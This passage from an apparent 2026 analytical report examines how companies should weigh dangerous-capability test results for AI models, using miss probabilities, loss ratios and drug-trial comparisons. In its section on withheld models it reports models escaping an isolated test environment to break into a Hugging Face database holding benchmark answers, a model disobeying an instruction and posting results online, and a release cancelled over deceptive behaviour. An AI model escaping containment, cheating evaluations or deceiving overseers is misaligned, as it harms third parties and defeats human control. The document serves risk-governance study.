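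Critics had made the same complaint in June 2025. OpenAI reported strong biology scores for o3 and said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, but it didn't explain why the scores fell short of its threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but that didn't show Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous. The critics also objected to how the companies elicited their models' abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then later reported about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts.

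The critics chose their examples to make a case, and they acknowledged that outsiders couldn't see enough to check elicitation systematically. Reed and colleagues' audit is more careful, but it covers only three documents. Kaur's review of nine disclosures is preliminary, and it found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. All of them found that developers published too little information with their results for an outsider to judge how likely a miss was. They don't show that any of the three models had a capability that its tests missed.

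### What has changed in 2026

Some documents now contain more of the reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has separate sections on the threat of new chemical and biological weapons, the models' current capabilities, the company's safeguards, the overall risk and what lies ahead. OpenAI has begun to date its corrections. In the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026), it recorded on 22 September that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. A board's report needs a similar log so that nobody can quietly replace an early estimate.

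Developers have also become more open about doubt. Anthropic said it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 as a precaution because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system, "Model 2", than it had been in earlier reports. Its reason, as quoted by Axios, was that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

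When models improve but their test scores stop rising, the right-task link gets weaker and the miss probability rises. If the report says only "less confident", the board can't tell how much that probability has risen.

Outside reviewers have shown that a conclusion can rest on little evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The staff know well how the model behaves, but they work for one company and may all have the same blind spots, which surveying a few more of them would do little to correct.

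Comparison with a stronger model has become another way to reach a clear result. In the June system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't cross the threshold for automating AI research, since it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a sensible argument for a low prior, but it depends on the verdict about Mythos 5. If the tests missed the capability in Mythos 5, the comparison could repeat the mistake for Sonnet 5.

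OpenAI's findings on Astra are easier to interpret than a negative result because the tests found the dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at the Critical threshold doesn't need step-by-step human direction. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack through them. When a test finds no dangerous capability, the report needs an equally concrete description of what the test would have detected and how often.

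None of the conclusions quoted here includes a miss probability. The 2026 documents are better at stating that tests may fall short than at estimating how often they do. The evidence on Google DeepMind ends with the Gemini 2.5 Pro report of June 2025, so it can't show whether the company has improved since then.

### What stays out of the public version

A full report would be useful to an attacker. It may name an untested route to harm as the main reason for a miss, and its elicitation section may explain how to get the most dangerous work out of the model. McCaslin and colleagues advise leaving out little-known facts about particular pathogens and details of how to obtain weapons or carry out critical steps of an attack. A developer may also have commercial reasons to protect its methods. Publishing a whole test would spoil it, because later models might learn the answers in training.

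The public version should keep the probabilities and other figures but remove details that would help someone cause harm. It can describe a neglected route to harm as "one route not tested" and still include it in the miss probability. A sample question can usually appear with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps blacked out. An attacker gains almost nothing from reading that a test misses 31 in 100 capable models, that elicitation is the largest source of doubt, or that one expert in five disagreed. The number of trials, the detection rate on the control, the prior and the range are usually just as harmless.

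Someone else then has to check the details withheld from the public. STREAM doesn't mark a developer down for withholding sensitive details if the developer shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Bowen and colleagues similarly want government bodies to receive the detailed methods and results. The independent body should state what it examined and what it concluded, because confirming only that it received the elicitation details wouldn't show readers whether the elicitation was any good.

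*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for documenting AI tests, adds some protection against selective reporting by recording who received the results and when, and whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting it. It also suggests publishing a hash of a confidential plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document changes the code. A developer could publish the hash of its first report before testing and show the report only to a reviewer, who could confirm that nobody had altered it since. A hash doesn't prove that there was only one plan, so the developer should also deposit the plan with the reviewer before the test begins.

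Outside review works only if somebody requests it and the reviewer can publish disagreements. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so. METR (2026) did review the February report. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining its process and the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. Readers without access to the confidential material can at least see how the reviewer's opinion changed.

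## Weighing the remaining risk against cost and delay

A team may report to its board that a cleared model has a 3.7% chance of being dangerous. The board can't tell from that figure alone whether the risk is low enough, because that depends on how large a loss each possible mistake would cause. The loss ratio, L, is the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly withholding a safe one.

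### The release rule

In the running example, the test clears 841 models, of which 31 have the capability and 810 don't. Count the loss from needlessly withholding one safe model as 1 unit, so that releasing one dangerous model costs L units. Releasing all 841 would cost 31 × L units, and withholding them all would cost 810. Release is therefore the better choice only if L is below 810/31, or about 26. The general rule is:

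release only if residual probability / (1 − residual probability) ≤ 1 / L

The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous, here 31 to 810, or about 1 to 26. With a loss ratio of 10, a board can accept a residual probability of up to 9.1%. At a ratio of 100, the limit is about 1%, and at 1,000 it is about 0.1%. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) uses the same comparison for ordinary choices to launch a change or roll it back, with losses that the stakeholders define.

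A board usually withholds a model only until it has better evidence or stronger safeguards, so the loss from withholding a safe model is whatever is lost during the delay. If the board counts the product's whole value instead, L will be too small and release will be too easy to justify.

The table gives the highest loss ratio at which a cleared model passes the rule under each of the three test plans described earlier, with a 10% false-alarm rate.

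| Prior probability | Test now | Two more weeks | Two more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 142 | 193 | 356 |
| 10% | 26 | 35 | 65 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 7.3 |

Kaur derives the same rule and uses it to set the standard of evidence before the test. A clear result multiplies the odds of danger by some factor below 1, and the rule is met only if that factor is no greater than:

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

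For a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts, all without a harmful answer, would provide that much evidence against a dangerous model when the alternative is a model with half its harm rate. It takes 915 prompts if the dangerous model's harm rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. Kaur considers 915 prompts easily achievable with existing practice and 92,097 out of reach. At the running example's prior odds of 1 to 9, τ rises to 0.09, and the first two prompt counts fall to 478 and 4,813.

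These sample sizes are enough only if too few trials are the only reason for a miss. In the running example, a clear result multiplies the odds by 0.31/0.90, or 0.34. To bring this multiplier down to 0.09, the team would have to cut the miss probability to about 8%. More trials can't do that, because weak elicitation, concealment and unsuitable tasks alone keep the miss probability above 27%. A board with a loss ratio of 100 therefore needs a different kind of test or some protection that works even if the model is dangerous.

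### What two more weeks of testing are worth

A test is useful to a board only if some result would change its decision. In the running example, the odds of danger after an alarm are 69 to 90, so a board with a loss ratio below 1.3 would release the model anyway. A board with a ratio above 26 would withhold it even after a clear result. A board with a ratio between those values would release the model after a clear result and withhold it after an alarm.

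Suppose the board's ratio lies in that range, and the team offers to spend two more weeks on elicitation, which would cut the miss probability from 31% to 23%. Since one model in ten has the capability, the joint probability would fall from 3.10% to 2.28%, or by 0.81 percentage points. The developer would release about eight fewer dangerous models out of every 1,000.

If detecting the capability prevents the whole loss, the extra weeks save 0.0081 times that loss on average. They pay for themselves when:

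loss from releasing a dangerous model > cost of the delay / 0.0081

The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from a dangerous release would exceed about 123 times the cost of the delay. If a two-week delay costs $10 million, including the $150,000 for testing, that threshold is about $1.2 billion. The multiple is about 616 with a prior of 2% and about 25 with a prior of 50%. It doubles if detection would prevent only half of the loss, for instance because another developer releases a similar model a month later.

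The calculation so far ignores false alarms, and harder elicitation may also make more safe models fail the test. Suppose it raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12%, so that 18 more safe models fail out of every 1,000 models tested. If needlessly withholding a safe model costs ten times as much as the two-week delay, those extra false alarms add 18% to the cost of the plan and raise the multiple from 123 to 145. If it costs 100 times as much, the multiple rises to about 345.

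If a board has a loss ratio of 20 and considers needless withholding as bad as ten two-week delays, it would consider a dangerous release as bad as 200 of them. That is above the threshold of 145, so the board should take the extra two weeks, even though the model would pass the release rule without them. The rule only compares releasing the model now with withholding it, so it doesn't show whether a short wait would be better than both.

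### What delay costs, and to whom

While a release is delayed, users lose whatever good the model would have done, and this loss is easy to overlook. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece on drug approval, points out that newspapers can identify the victims of a bad drug, while people who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". It is similarly hard to count the security staff who could have used a withheld AI model to find and repair weaknesses.

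The developer loses revenue and research time. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security standards also took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, says this pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

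A delayed developer may also lose sales to competitors, but the public loses very little if customers switch to a rival's model that is just as good and just as safe. If the rival's model is more dangerous, the calculation should include the resulting harm to the public. Boards should also avoid adding lost revenue to the full value that users would have got from the product. That would count the revenue twice, because users pay it out of that value.

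Competitors sometimes slow down too, so a developer that delays a release falls less far behind. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic said the decision was independent of any security incident.

### A withheld model can still do harm

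A withheld model can still do harm, as the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face showed, but the release rule treats it as harmless. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions and of a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held the answers. The public had no access to either version. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly.

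Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, its internal versions were more dangerous in this respect than the one it sold. Internal use may also give a model access to company code and messages, and outsiders may steal the model.

In the calculation, some of the loss from a dangerous model therefore occurs even if the board withholds it. If a fraction f of that loss remains while the company keeps using the model, only the rest depends on the decision, so the effective loss ratio is L × (1 − f). With L = 30 and f = 20%, it is 24. A model that failed the rule at 30 may pass at 24, because withholding it prevents less of the loss than the board had assumed.

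This would be a poor reason to release the model. The board has left out a third choice, which is to restrict or stop the model's internal use as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy, since replaced, that set the same conditions for storing a model as for deploying it. OpenAI now also reviews models before they are finished, and writes a safety case before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that older safety frameworks had focused mainly on deploying finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

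Testing itself can cause this kind of harm. To draw out a model's full hacking ability, a team removes restrictions on the model, gives it tools and lets it run for a long time, which also makes an escape more damaging. The two extra weeks of elicitation in the running example therefore add safety risk as well as expense. A team can reduce that risk with better isolation, but should include what remains when weighing the plan. In September, a model in training still got limited internet access through a faulty network setting, which led to the 11-day halt.

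### The comparison with drug trials

Drug regulators have faced the same tradeoff for much longer. They can err by approving a drug that doesn't work and has harmful side effects, or by rejecting one that would have helped. By convention, trials limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what the limit would be if regulators set it by weighing the harm from each error.

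They measured harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. From US data on the burden of disease, they put the harm from a drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient. The harm from rejecting a good drug is the severity of the disease it would have treated:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Years lived with disability are weighted by the severity of each condition. The average severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

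The model also includes the harm done by the trial itself. If the drug doesn't work, everyone in the treatment group suffers its side effects without benefit. If it works, each additional patient in the trial delays it for everyone who has the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that adding 1,000 patients to each group does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug altogether. They give the drug an even chance of working, then search for the combination of trial size and approval standard that minimises the expected harm.

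| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Chance of rejecting an effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

For pancreatic cancer, the best limit is about 11 times the conventional one, and the best trial is less than half the size of the best trial for prostate cancer, because waiting would harm patients too much. For prostate cancer, the conventional limit is too lax. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

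An AI developer could adopt the drug model's method but not its numbers. The drug model's loss ratio, meaning the harm from a bad approval divided by the harm from a lost cure, is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer. Kaur's example for AI uses 100. A ratio that high requires a far lower miss probability than any in the table, so the 27.9% doesn't support lenient AI tests. Regulators also have national statistics on deaths and disability, while AI developers have no comparable record of harm from dangerous capabilities. The patients who risk a drug's side effects are also the people it might cure, whereas a bioweapon's victims may never have used the AI model.

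Montazerhodjat and Lo also run the calculation backwards to find which losses would make a given standard the best one. A conventional trial with the 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of recognising a good drug would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. All 25 deadly diseases they studied are more severe than that. A board can do the same calculation with its own record. If it releases the model in the running example, it is acting as if its loss ratio were 26 or less, and its members can discuss whether they believe the ratio is that low.

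Regulators have been slow to move away from fixed error rates. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with prior evidence. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the guidance's first proposed approach is still to calibrate the trial to the rate of mistaken approvals.

### Choices between release and refusal

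A board has more options than full release and refusal. The table compares four options for the 841 cleared models in the running example, using a loss ratio of 30. The losses are invented, based on the assumptions that strong safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model and that using them causes a tenth of the loss from withholding a safe one.

| Option | Loss per dangerous model | Loss per safe model | Total for 31 dangerous and 810 safe models |
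|---|---|---|---|
| Release without extra safeguards | 30 | 0 | 930 |
| Withhold, but keep using it internally | 6 | 1 | 996 |
| Withhold and stop internal use | 0 | 1.1 | 891 |
| Release with strong safeguards | 3 | 0.1 | 174 |

Here the safeguards are by far the best option, and they would still be the best if they prevented only 13% of the harm. If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad, the loss ratio is 3,000 and the total for releasing with safeguards rises to 9,381, while the total for stopping all use stays at 891. The safeguards would then have to prevent more than 99% of the harm to be the better choice.

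It is hard to show that safeguards work that well. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm is prevented, and an attacker whose request is refused can try another.

OpenAI has repeatedly applied safeguards before it knew whether a model needed them. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, it described plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. It later acknowledged that its strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities and added filters to block harmful answers. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification that does not require confirmation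 that the model has the capability.

The company did the same with Astra at the next level up. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools, including during training and evaluation. It didn't conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September. If it had waited until then to act, it would have used Astra internally under weaker controls for another 25 days.

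Precautions of this kind are worthwhile when the harm they are expected to prevent exceeds their cost. With a residual probability of 3.7% and safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, they are worthwhile if a dangerous release would cost more than about 30 times as much as the safeguards. A board can therefore justify them without believing that the model is dangerous, but it needs to know which level they were built for, since protections designed for High may be inadequate for a model that is actually Critical. If a developer treats every new model as High, outsiders can't tell whether it thinks the chance that a model has reached that level is 5% or 95%.

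Restricted access limits who can use the dangerous part of a model. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions and planned to admit more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The safety checks can also interrupt work unrelated to security. These losses are the same kind that a delay causes, but smaller.

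In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and admits more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to reveal faulty safeguards, but they are unlikely to reveal a missed biological capability, because laboratory work takes weeks and the first customers are probably not trying to build a weapon.

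A longer head start can help defenders even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because they can use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers get it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the head start that maximizes the laboratory's own payoff. That head start shrinks as delay becomes more expensive and grows with the jump in capability, so a company under commercial pressure would choose a short one even if attackers were just as dangerous. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) instead adds up the welfare of everyone affected when a developer releases a model that anyone can download. Its calculation for a defenders-first release includes a yearly loss from delay and the harm that builds up before the public release, so a longer head start isn't automatically safer.

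Monitoring after release can replace some testing beforehand. Knowledge at Wharton's *the just right zone for medical device regulation* reports research finding that better information from devices already in use would let regulators relax the tests before approval. This works when harm appears gradually and the maker can withdraw the product. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also can't undo harm already done, such as an epidemic.

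### When the possible loss is catastrophic

If the worst outcome would be a million times as bad as a needless delay, the release rule seems to require a residual probability of no more than one in a million, which no test could establish. In the earlier calculation, a 1% chance that the whole analysis was worthless kept the residual probability above 0.1%, however many trials the team ran. A critic could conclude that the rule always forbids release and that the arithmetic has no real effect on the decision.

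The objection partly depends on treating a dangerous capability as if it were a catastrophe. L should reflect the average loss from releasing a dangerous model, and most such releases might end without the worst outcome. If one such release in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe a million times as bad as a needless delay, that possibility adds 100 to L. The board then has to justify the one-in-10,000 estimate, and an error in it changes L in proportion. If the board counts unlikely catastrophes from release, it should also count unlikely disasters that the withheld model might have prevented, provided the evidence for them is equally good.

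This reply only partly answers the objection. When the answer depends on a tiny, poorly known probability, a board may do better to set a fixed limit on the risk of catastrophe and compare costs and benefits only for options within that limit. Suppose the limit is one in 100,000 per release. If a model has a 3.7% chance of being dangerous and a dangerous model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 3.7 in 100,000. That exceeds the limit, so the board rejects the release however profitable the model is. With safeguards that prevent nine in ten catastrophes, the risk falls to 0.37 in 100,000, and the board can then compare costs and benefits.

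Such a limit stops a large enough profit from outweighing a catastrophe, but applying it requires the same uncertain probabilities as the rule. It also applies to one release at a time. A hundred releases that each barely met it would together carry a risk of about one in 1,000, so a regulator would want a limit for the whole industry too.

In its November statement, OpenAI proposed limiting capability rather than risk. It called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This approach would require a common measure of capability, but no estimate of the damage a catastrophe would cause. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,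 accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, because a board can release a delayed model later but can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable" among its criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. Being able to decide later is valuable only if the board will know more by then. Irreversibility therefore supports a delay with a specific purpose, such as outside testing or new safeguards, more than an open-ended one.

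### When the inputs are guesses

A board can often decide on release without knowing its exact loss ratio, which is useful because nobody can say whether that ratio should be 40 or 60. In the running example, release passes the rule at loss ratios up to about 84 with the most favourable estimates for every link, and up to about 12 with the least favourable. A board whose members all put the ratio below 12 can therefore release the model without settling the disputed estimates, and one whose members all put it above 84 should withhold it or add safeguards. The disputed estimates matter only for ratios between 12 and 84, where the board can ask which estimate would change the decision and spend money on improving that one.

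Montazerhodjat and Lo found something similar for drugs. In their model, the best limit on mistaken approvals hardly depends on the number of patients once a disease affects more than 200,000 people, so a rough count is enough. The limit depends strongly on how severe the disease is, so severity needs a more careful estimate.

The range in the running example still assumes a prior of 10%. If board members also disagree about the prior, the answer will be unclear for a much wider range of loss ratios. In that case the calculation doesn't settle the decision, and the minutes should record that the board relied on judgement.

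### When other people bear the harm

Hugging Face suffered the breach even though it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A company that counts only its own losses will use a loss ratio that is too low. Suppose the true ratio, counting everyone affected, is 100. Suppose also that the company bears a tenth of the harm from a dangerous release, through lawsuits and lost trust, and half of the loss from needless delay, while its users bear the other half. Its private ratio is then (0.1 × 100) / (0.5 × 1), or 20. At odds of 1 to 26, release is in the company's interest, although it fails the rule by a wide margin when everyone's losses are counted. Commercial pressure can lower the company's ratio further.

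The board can correct the sum by including losses to outsiders, but it would then be deciding what other people's safety is worth without asking them. Affected groups may also disagree with one another. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company whose shareholders would pay for wrongful-death lawsuits. They argue that an explicit calculation can include each group's view openly and consistently.

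An AI developer could publish the loss ratio it used and show how its decision would change at higher ratios. Some rules already require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A stated ratio would make those reasons easier to dispute. If a developer said it released a model because it put the loss ratio at 20, a hospital association could reply that an attack on hospitals alone would justify a ratio of 200. However, publishing the ratio would not give the association the power to stop the release.

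## Why decision-makers ignore the estimate

A board that follows the release rule minimises the expected loss to everyone affected. But its members also answer to shareholders, compete with other developers and may later be questioned by lawyers. Each of these pressures can lead them to disregard a miss probability of 31%, even if they understand it.

### Delay is easier to see than a miss

An executive who delays a launch by two weeks has to explain the missed date and the lost revenue, but the benefit is much harder to show. In the running example, two more weeks of elicitation would catch about eight extra dangerous models in every 1,000. More than 99 times in 100, the extra work would catch no additional dangerous model, and colleagues could easily call the delay a waste.

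People may never trace the harm from a missed capability to the executive who accepted the risk. An attacker might use several models, escape capture or strike after the executive has left the company. Suppose the executive expects to be blamed for every delay but for only one in ten harms from a missed capability. If we ignore false alarms, the two-week delay is worthwhile for the public if a dangerous release would do more than about 123 times as much harm as the delay. For the executive's career, that threshold is about 1,230 times.

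Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes how General Motors (GM) knew the cost of recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch years before anyone had counted the deaths. The switch, used in some of its cars, could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and possibly disabling the airbags. In 2007, GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't start one until 2014. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation scheme had accepted 50 death claims.

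The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $9.1 million. At that value, preventing 13 deaths was worth $118 million and preventing 50 was worth $455 million, so either death toll would have justified the recall. Viscusi found no public evidence that GM had weighed the recall's cost against the expected deaths. The regulator could fine GM only $35 million for failing to report the defect, about a third of what the recall would have cost.

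Investigators could examine the wrecked cars, but it would be much harder to show that a particular AI model had made an attack possible.

### A competitor may release first

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend two more weeks on testing. A company that skips the extra testing has an expected loss of $6 million from a missed capability. If one company launches while the other waits, it takes $8 million of business from its rival. The table uses these invented figures to show the first company's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

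| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 0 | −8 |
| First company launches | +2 | −6 |

The first company is $2 million better off if it launches, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and each loses $6 million, although neither would lose anything if both waited. If each company expected to lose more than $8 million from skipping the test, both would wait. Competition therefore does the most damage when most of the harm from a miss would fall on outsiders.

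A board may also argue that delay is pointless because a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. This can be a good reason to expect less benefit from delay, but every developer can make the same argument at the same time.

Some public statements fit this account. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for the whole industry to slow down. Opponents of a slowdown warn that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. But a leading company might also favour a general slowdown to protect its lead. None of these statements shows that a board cut a particular test short because of a rival.

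### A written estimate can be used in court

A cautious executive may not want a written record that the board accepted a 31% miss probability to save two weeks. If a missed capability leads to a disaster, the victims' lawyers may obtain the evaluation team's report, and such a record would help their case.

Viscusi tested how people react to such documents in two experiments with 489 and 206 jury-eligible US adults. In the first, participants read about a car company that had decided against a safer electrical system, which would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. The victims' families had already received compensation. Participants decided whether the company should also pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and if so, how much. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision.

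| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and risks | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

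The last two rows come from the second experiment. In the second and third rows, the company's analysis supported its decision, because the change would have cost more per life saved than the value the company placed on a life. Participants still imposed much larger awards than when the company had done no analysis. They were harshest when the company valued life most highly. Viscusi suggests they treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt the punishment had to exceed it.

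These results give a company some reason to avoid written estimates, but most participants also wanted to punish the company that had analysed nothing. When the company explained why it made such analyses, the median award was no higher than in the no-analysis case, and fewer people favoured punishment. The fourth row may be the most relevant to an AI developer. A board that disregards its staff's estimate could fare worse in court than one that can explain how it used the estimate.

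The size of the effect in real trials is uncertain. MacCoun replies in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that simulations can demonstrate a bias but can't measure its size in court. Participants also answered alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and groups are somewhat less prone than individuals to judging a past decision by its outcome. MacCoun adds that the awards may partly reflect a moral objection to trading lives against costs, and explaining the arithmetic better would not remove that objection. Viscusi reports in the abstract of *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but in the 2015 account reports only that it made them larger.

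Real verdicts are harder to interpret because the companies' analyses were often poor. In 1999, a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM after a fuel-tank fire burned six people. The plaintiffs used a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs argued that moving the tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that the change would have been worth about $77 per car with a sound value for life. The jury may have punished GM for undervaluing lives as much as for making the calculation.

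GM later told its staff to avoid certain words in reports, including "safety", "defect" and "dangerous". Managers at safety meetings would nod in agreement to action they had no intention of taking. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits encouraged this culture, but acknowledges that nobody has shown it did. An AI developer with the same fear could replace "31%" with "extensive testing found no evidence of the capability". Lawyers would then have less to quote, but the board would also have less information to act on.

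### Choosing not to know

A board can avoid an unwelcome estimate by never asking for one. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether people avoid information because it might be unwelcome in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Each participant chose between one option that paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and another that paid each of them $5. When participants could see both people's payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

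In another version, participants could see only their own $6 or $5. The stranger's payments were either the same as before or reversed, so that the $6 option also gave the stranger more. Participants could find out which for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. When the payments were the same as before, only 38% chose the equal split. Many people who would have been fair with full information kept the extra dollar when they could avoid learning whether it hurt the stranger.

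For a board, pressing the button means ordering another test or asking for the miss probability. A board that does neither can launch the model and sincerely say that it knew of no serious risk. These steps also take time and money, which gives the board a respectable excuse for skipping them.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a stricter experiment that controlled for other explanations. But people also have motives other than selfishness. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 22.5% of participants ignored information when their own money was at stake, and 20.4% did so when they were dividing money between other people. Some people may want to avoid a difficult choice. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* didn't find the effect in a bribery experiment. All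 these experiments involved individuals making small decisions. Directors have legal duties and colleagues who may ask questions, so the share of directors who avoid information could be quite different.

People who do receive bad news can still explain it away. An executive might accept the range of 10% to 68% but decide that the true figure must be near 10% because this team is unusually good. The executive can then ignore the central estimate without disputing any of the calculations.

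### Pressures on the evaluation team

Evaluators have interests too. A developer's own evaluators depend on it for their salaries and promotions, and may own shares that would lose value if a launch failed. Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models, which developers usually grant voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

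These pressures can push the reported figure up as well as down. Suppose a team's honest estimate is 31%, but it expects the board to dismiss anything above 20% as alarmist. It may report 15% in the hope of getting at least a few more days of testing. Another team, worried mainly about being blamed for a disaster, can report 60% so that its warning is on record if the board launches anyway and something goes wrong. If the board instead delays the launch needlessly, the delay mostly hurts other departments.

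Once the board suspects exaggeration, it will start to discount the estimates. If it halves every figure, it will treat an honest estimate of 31% as about 15%, which gives even an honest team a reason to report 62%. Eventually the reported number reflects office politics more than the test. This argument is based only on incentives and doesn't show how often AI evaluators deliberately overstate or understate their estimates.

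### Challenger

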